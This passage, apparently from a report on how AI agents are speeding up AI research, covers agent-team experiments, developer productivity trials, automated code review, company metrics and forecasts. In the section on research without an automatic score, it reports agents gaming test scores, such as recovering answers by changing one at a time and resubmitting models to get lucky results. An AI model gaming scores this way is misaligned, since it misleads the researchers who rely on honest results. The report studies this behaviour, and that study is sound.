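| 16 to 50 | $1,100 | About $30 |
| 50 to 60 | $2,400 | About $130 |
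| 60 to 66 | $10,300 | About $1,300 |

A human team would probably also have found the last points harder to gain, and we can't calculate an expenditure horizon from these figures without knowing what such a team would have spent. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to the agents' similarity. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main source of training examples, and they eventually used only 27 of the 447 datasets available. When one agent later started again with different data, its model reached about 55 while the team's best was near 62, so the agent abandoned the attempt.

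The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for training runs and tests, and only 9% working. Even if they had worked instantly, they would have finished at most about 9% sooner.

Cooperation helped more. One agent's training took the model to 61.7, and combining models from several agents raised this to 65.5. The people in charge gave no research advice, but they had to prompt this cooperation. For almost 16 hours, the agents read one another's files without exchanging any models. Then the operator told the agents that only the team's best result would count, and within a minute one of them had fetched a teammate's model.

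### Research without an automatic score

In all of these team projects, the agents received a score for each method they tested. Anthropic chose its problem because this kind of scoring made it unusually well suited to automation. Much of AI research has no such score until someone decides what to measure and builds a test for it.

That work can take considerable human effort even when the goal is simple. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents taught robots to push a block into position and insert pins into holes. Before working alone, the agents had to build a system that recognised success and reset the scene after each attempt, while people supplied examples and corrected mistakes. Eight agents with eight robots then solved the block task in about two hours, while one agent with one robot took five. The number of tokens needed for success grew much faster than the time fell.

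Agents can also raise a score without solving the problem. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking the score. The researchers disqualified such entries but had not predicted any of the tricks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 methods, most often an agent resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance.

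A method that genuinely improves a test score may still be of little use to a company. Wen and colleagues note that it also has to run efficiently on the company's hardware and work with its existing systems, which their score didn't measure. Some model faults have no test, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one.

Progress toward other goals can be measured, but not often, because each test takes too long or costs too much. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about 30 minutes to train on one chip. Experiments on a fault that appears only after a model has worked for days would take much longer. METR notes that testing a new training method on the largest models can cost millions of dollars.

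Anthropic suggests that many cheap attempts might make up for agents' lack of research taste, which would shift the bottleneck from having ideas to evaluating them. This is plausible when a bad idea wastes half an hour on one chip. But when testing an idea costs millions, a company can afford few bad ones, so it still needs someone who can tell which ideas are worth testing.

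## Trials and field data on programmers who use AI

In the experiments above, agents did most of the work themselves. In most software companies, programmers use AI to write code, which people then check, combine with other code and release. Data on these programmers show how much of the gain in coding remains after these later steps.

### METR's randomised trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a person types, took 56% less time. But most programming is less self-contained, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar programs.

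*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of AI on real work. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

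The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and had unwritten conventions that the AI didn't follow. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between what they believed and what happened is still a reason to be careful with people's own estimates.

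In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI would save 20 of the 100 hours, but the trial would show no saving if the developer left out those four tasks.

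A reanalysis supports this explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup across all tasks, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, which are the ones they had most reason to leave out. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who did other work while an agent was running also found it hard to report their time.

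Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's own estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

### A company that ordered its output doubled

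*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, starting in June 2025. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging adds those changes to the main program, usually after someone has reviewed them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

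Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use, reaching about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

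The rest of the increase reached all developers at once. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance through better models, so its full effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.1 times. The effect could also be smaller, since two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

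Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. This fits the first METR trial, where developers worked on mature projects.

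The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company responded mainly by using AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Careful review did not get faster either. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

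The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, so the company apparently did not start merging a lot of obviously broken code. But developers only undo a change when they notice a problem, so code that works today but is hard to maintain would not show up in this figure. He and colleagues also had no data on service failures.

### From code to release

A merged pull request may still be far from something people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through six stages. Developers write lines of code in files, group their changes into commits and propose one or more commits as a pull request, which becomes part of a project once it is merged. They then publish a numbered version of the project, called a release.

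The study covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises as they work, and agents that work alone and then submit a pull request.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
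| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The last column adds up gains from different groups of developers, so no single group achieved all of them. It also gives every developer equal weight, but supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. The 62% figure is probably closer to what a full-time researcher would gain.

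Demirer and colleagues could not assign tools at random, so they matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the tool's effect, because developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period. Using the previous year also avoided comparisons with people who were using AI without leaving public traces.

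As a check, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after programmers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers. So busy periods could explain part of the 109% gain from supervised agents, but not most of it.

The gain shrinks along the way because each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. In the study's model, when one stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

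[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and effort at the next stage. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this increase, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and, three stages later, 1.09 times as many releases, compared with a measured 1.10. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

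Overall, releases grew roughly as the fourth root of commits, since 2.8^0.25 is about 1.3. At that rate, doubling commits would raise releases by 19%. The exponent happens to equal the study's value of σ, but the two numbers measure different things. Unlike the model, the fourth root has no upper limit.

That limit holds only if AI helps only with writing code. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's maximum, and raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than it predicts. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping with later stages. Their model also omits the possibility that programmers who spend less time writing code will spend more time reviewing and releasing it.

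Counting releases may understate progress, because a release with ten improvements counts the same as a release with one. Data on users suggest that it overstates progress instead. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to discover them.

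### Whether AI can take over review

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who think human review limits the gains from AI and people who want humans to stay accountable at every step. If a company requires a human to review every change, review will limit its output no matter how good AI reviewers become.

Meta no longer requires human review for low-risk changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which Meta built because reviewers were falling behind. The number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Developers later undid the changes it merged a third as often as other changes, and its median review took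 35% less time than human review.

The error rate is low partly because RADAR accepts only changes that a risk model and several other checks rate as safe. For code written by people, only the safest 5% of changes are eligible by default.

AI reviewers are also getting better at finding bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each with a bug that people had eventually found and fixed. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, while Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Opus 5 identified 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the code, so it would have improved on the original human review in many cases.

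But the AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. They also did worse on large, varied code changes. The test can't measure how many bugs both people and AI miss.

Giving human reviewers an AI assistant may not save much time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped experts find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and didn't make them faster. Meta and the company that doubled its output eased the review bottleneck by letting some changes through without a human reviewer. The evidence so far suggests that AI is removing this bottleneck for routine changes, while complex changes still have to wait for human reviewers.

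### From programmers to AI researchers

Organisations that develop AI seem to be reviewing code less closely too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell by 64% on pull requests that showed signs of AI use and by 54% on the rest. Some of the drop could be because the code has become wordier.

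None of these studies measured research findings. More of the gain in coding could reach the final result in research than in commercial software, because the code for an experiment may have to run only once and needs little maintenance and no customers. Experimental code is also often new, and AI helped most with new code at the company He and colleagues studied. This advantage is less likely for the large, long-lived programs that companies use to train their biggest models.

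Checking may matter more in research, however, because a bug in an experiment can produce a convincing false result that misleads other researchers, whereas app users often report the bugs they encounter. Faster coding also does not shorten training runs, so Amdahl's law still limits the overall speedup.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In Demirer and colleagues' data, lines of code grew 17.3-fold while commits grew only 2.8-fold, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

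## What AI companies measure in their own research

Kwa worked from lines of code because AI companies publish few direct measurements of research progress. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also released figures on how much their agents work, how often they succeed and how fast the companies' models improve. The counts of hours and code are precise, but it is hard to tell how much progress they represent. The figures on model improvement come much closer to measuring progress, but agents are only one possible cause of that improvement.

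### Agent hours and spending

OpenAI measures its agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 per researcher in October. That is about 46 hours, equivalent to about two agents running day and night for each researcher. Agents may spend much of that time waiting for training runs, as they did in the *Athanor* experiment.

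The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of human labour costs $1,200, half the value of the median researcher's daily AI use in October. OpenAI's own cost of providing the AI is probably lower than the list price.

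OpenAI also asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40% of their team. If that is the most they would give up, six people with agents are about as useful to them as ten without, which Redwood Research would call a parallel labor acceleration of about 1.7. At 5.7 agent-workdays per person each workday, the six people's agents do about 34 agent-workdays of work in place of four colleagues, or eight or nine for each human workday replaced. This is a crude calculation from a hypothetical question, but it shows how agents can work several times as many hours as people while increasing a team's output by a much smaller factor.

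### What agents and researchers do

In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly to write code for experiments and infrastructure. By August, they used agents more for every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents wrote. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system.

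Agents have also replaced some conversations between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them and used the time to improve its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked them instead. This is some of the most direct evidence that agents can reduce coordination overhead in an AI company, although OpenAI doesn't estimate how many hours were saved.

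Choosing good ideas remained more of a human job. In interviews, OpenAI researchers criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for pretraining the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

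### How often agents finish a task

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, with nobody stepping in, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The October results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference (running a finished model for its users).

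Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. If they gave agents only those two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from 10% to 50% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. The mix could also have shifted toward tasks that agents are less likely to complete, since OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. In that case, the figures would understate how much the agents improved.

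How much time an agent saves depends on its success rate and on how long people spend explaining tasks and checking results. Suppose a researcher spends 45 minutes explaining a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, she spends an average of 3.06 hours per task, slightly more than she would without the agent. At 46% she spends 2.37 hours, and at 79% she spends 1.38. Doubling the success rate can therefore turn a small loss of time into a useful saving. Even an agent that never failed would let her finish only four times as many tasks, unless it also needed less explaining and checking.

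OpenAI's agents still needed a lot of human attention on long tasks. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. Checking an agent's finished work can also take a lot of work. In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

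### Anthropic's conflicting figures

Anthropic's figures for 2026 range from an eightfold increase to less than a doubling.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, April–June 2026 compared with 2021–2024 |
| About 4 times | The median employee's estimate of their own output with Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 |
| 26% | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led, August 2026 |
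| Less than 2 times | Speed of AI research compared with having no AI help, August 2026 |

The first figure is the largest because it counts only code, and agents can write code that people wouldn't have bothered with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The fourfold estimate covers all of an employee's work but comes from a survey of 130 people judging themselves. The news site Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic believes the true gain is somewhat lower.

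METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on an earlier staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's first trial with programmers had also shown that people are bad at estimating productivity gains from AI.

Even if Anthropic's employees do produce four times as much, its models may improve less than twice as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress by raising employee output would take about ten times the increase it observed, or roughly a 40-fold increase. Redwood Research is very sceptical of that estimate and thinks a fivefold increase would be enough if the gain were equivalent to everyone working faster. It believes the required increase would be about eightfold under a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project.

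If progress depends on uplift raised to a fixed power, these three estimates imply that a fourfold uplift makes progress about 1.3, 1.8 or 1.6 times as fast. A true fourfold gain for employees could therefore fit Anthropic's view that its research was not yet moving twice as fast. The gap between employees' gains and the speed of research depends on how strongly compute, crowding and serial steps hold the company back, which the growth models in earlier sections try to estimate.

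The 26% figure is the share of work that Claude leads, not a measure of speed. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one example, Claude found and fixed the fault in a broken data pipeline, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The share was under 1% in February.

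By Amdahl's law, removing 26% of the work would make the whole project finish only 1.35 times as fast. The gain from the tasks Claude leads is smaller than that, because people still supervise them. But Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, so the index can't show the total speedup.

Anthropic estimated the total speedup in its August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x.

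METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also wrote that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

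### Whether Anthropic's models are improving faster

METR also examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

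METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

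METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

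That last finding bears directly on whether agents will run into the limits of large human teams, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw this evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. The index also covers well-defined tasks, and models could improve faster on these than on less structured work.

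Anthropic's progress may have sped up simply because it adopted an important training method later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started to build reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled more than a year later, so the same method could explain both accelerations. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first one.

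If the explanation is a new training method, the pace should rise once and then stay roughly steady, but agents should keep raising it as they improve, unless a bottleneck stops them.

A few strong models also strongly influence the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own estimates from the spring of 2026, in which the index grew 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. The second figure depends heavily on Mythos Preview's high score. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) drew another version of METR's chart, with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. This version fits the data quite well, so some of the apparent doubling might be a one-time gain.

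### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different measure of progress. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is

loss = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions.

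In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models had not seen in training. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, would suggest a slowdown instead.

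Agents could have contributed by finding better algorithms or preparing better data, but OpenAI may also have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and then used chips it hadn't been able to use well. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but treats it as the default explanation.

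The earlier data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The sevenfold figure therefore compares a burst of progress with a period when OpenAI was improving its models mainly in other ways. A company whose pretraining had improved steadily could have reached the same loss by the end of 2026 without any acceleration.

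Changes in how the models split text could also make the early slope too flat. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model predicts a passage of 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.40 per token, for a total of 100. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 200 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 100, but its average is 0.50. Mowshowitz is unsure whether OpenAI corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

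Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In 2026, loss fell much faster, but two capability indexes showed no matching break in their trends. METR hypothesizes that this gap arose because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens, according to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, the fall in loss is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly, but much weaker evidence that the company's research as a whole became seven times as fast.

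### Restrictions and scarce compute

Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Pachocki had also proposed using loss, along with other measurements, to set limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

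Lorica reports Anthropic's concerns that limiting pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Restricting one kind of research may therefore move a company's effort to another.

OpenAI's security restrictions on its Astra model offer some evidence on whether its researchers were short of compute. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted Astra to more secure environments because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

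Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, more of which might have stood idle if people or ideas had been the main bottleneck. This is only limited evidence that a shortage of compute had been holding back experiments, because a company with thousands of agents can easily fill spare chips with experiments of little value, as METR's agents seem to have done in the NanoGPT speedrun. To find out how scarce compute was, OpenAI would have to measure how much faster the other models improved with 17% more of it.

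### Measurements with a comparison group

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot compare their progress with that of an otherwise identical company that does not use agents. At OpenAI, agents improved while the company gained a lot of compute and changed its training methods. Any of these could make models improve faster. METR noted in July that measuring AI's contribution to faster progress also requires estimating how much the other inputs contributed.

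Comparing employees who use many agents with those who use few would not solve the problem, because researchers may start more agents when they are busy anyway. Employees who rarely use agents also benefit from tools and code that other people's agents wrote.

Researchers have proposed that companies track other measures, including how their employees spend their time, how often AI systems undermine human oversight, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of wages. If employees spend a growing part of the week checking agents' work, review is probably becoming a bottleneck. The capital share is harder to interpret because it rises both when agents replace people and when a company buys more chips for its experiments.

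A company could give each new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month early, then compare how much the two groups improved a training method with the same number of chips. Shared code would weaken the comparison by letting the early group's discoveries help the other teams, so the company would need to choose projects with little code in common. It would also need to judge the results without knowing which teams had the newer model.

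## Thought experiments, interviews and forecasts

No company has yet handed all of its research to agents, so nobody has measured how fast AI would improve if one did. Forecasters have to reason from hypothetical companies, researchers' opinions and trends that may not continue. Their estimates of the speedup from full automation range from 2x to 20x.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay published by the AI Futures Project, compares three AI companies with the same total computing power. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

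| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of each | Median of today's leading companies | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (years of one chip) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

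NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has replaced them with agents that each do 50 years of human work in one calendar year. SlowCorp's people have only a week, as if they worked at a fiftieth of normal speed. The companies have different numbers of chips only so that each has the same amount of total computing. The author estimates that running the agents would take about a fifth of AutomatedCorp's computing power.

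The author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp raises speed by the same factor of fifty and adds many more workers, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the author's best guess is about twenty times. Above that level, the author thinks a company would probably make at least three ordinary years of AI progress in one year, even if new ideas became harder to find.

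The argument also works in reverse. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from AutomatedCorp. Anyone who thinks slow workers would severely harm a company but fast ones would hardly help it needs to explain why the effects differ so much.

### Whether losses and gains are symmetric

Crowding might explain it. If the parallel-returns exponent λ is 0.4, having fifty times as many workers raises the pace by a factor of 50^0.4, or 4.8, which is about the same as making the original workers five times faster. AutomatedCorp's agents are also fifty times faster, so the company would keep most of its advantage even if the extra 196,000 agents added nothing.

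To allow for crowding, the author makes SlowCorp's workforce five times smaller than NormalCorp's and AutomatedCorp's fifty times larger. The two changes have about the same effect if the exponent is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2.

Parallel groups may also find the same insights. If fifty groups each find the same twenty, the company has twenty insights rather than a thousand. The author assumes that developers have already solved this problem, but the experiments with agent teams suggest that they had not by 2026. Faster agents would duplicate less work than extra agents, because a fast agent can read the last result before starting on the next idea.

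The effect of researcher quality could also be asymmetric. SlowCorp has no outstanding researchers, while AutomatedCorp has only outstanding ones. If a few outstanding researchers make most of a company's important decisions, losing them would hurt the company more than gaining thousands more would help it.

Some of SlowCorp's problems also aren't caused by slow workers. People need time to get started on a project, so a week may produce less than a fiftieth of a year's work. The author suggests imagining two weeks instead. SlowCorp also has 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody has designed research methods for that ratio. A company that had always worked this way would probably have automated more of its testing and would cope better. AutomatedCorp would have a different problem with time, because a two-week training run would be equivalent to almost two years for its agents.

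A more serious objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips. The author compares this to growing wheat: a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. The growth models can produce the same pattern. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, cutting labour to a fiftieth cuts research input to about a twenty-fifth, while increasing labour fiftyfold less than doubles it. At σ = 1, both changes alter research input by a factor of about 7.

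The author doubts that today's balance between researchers and compute is special. Research compute grew by a factor of more than ten million between 2012 and 2025, so researchers have worked with very different ratios of people to chips. The author also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people but have the same computers. These aliens could use the wheat argument to conclude that thinking at human speed would hardly help them, but most people would think they were wrong.

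A reader commented on the essay that the useful quantity is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, which did not grow ten-million-fold because the largest models grew too. Whitfill and Wu make the same assumption in their second model. The essay's author answered that an automated company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. The smaller model might use a thousandth of the training compute, which the author equated to giving up a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The reader found this plausible, but doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models through any number of experiments on models as small as GPT-2.

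### What AI researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar scenario. In it, thirty digital copies replace each employee, and each copy thinks thirty times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much labour. Unlike AutomatedCorp, the company keeps getting more chips at the recent rate, and it has enough spare computing power to run the copies.

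The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed that they were very unsure. If the pace depends on labour raised to a fixed power, their guesses imply an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44. The essay's guess of a twentyfold speedup implies an exponent of about 0.38, because AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp. That means each doubling of labour would speed up progress only slightly less than the most optimistic of the researchers' guesses implies.

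Most of the five thought the main bottleneck was the time needed to run experiments. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. Another expected agents to use up the easy improvements and then face diminishing returns unless the company got more chips.

They disagreed about how much agents could improve the choice of experiments. One thought people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a company that picked more of those could gain a lot from the same chips.

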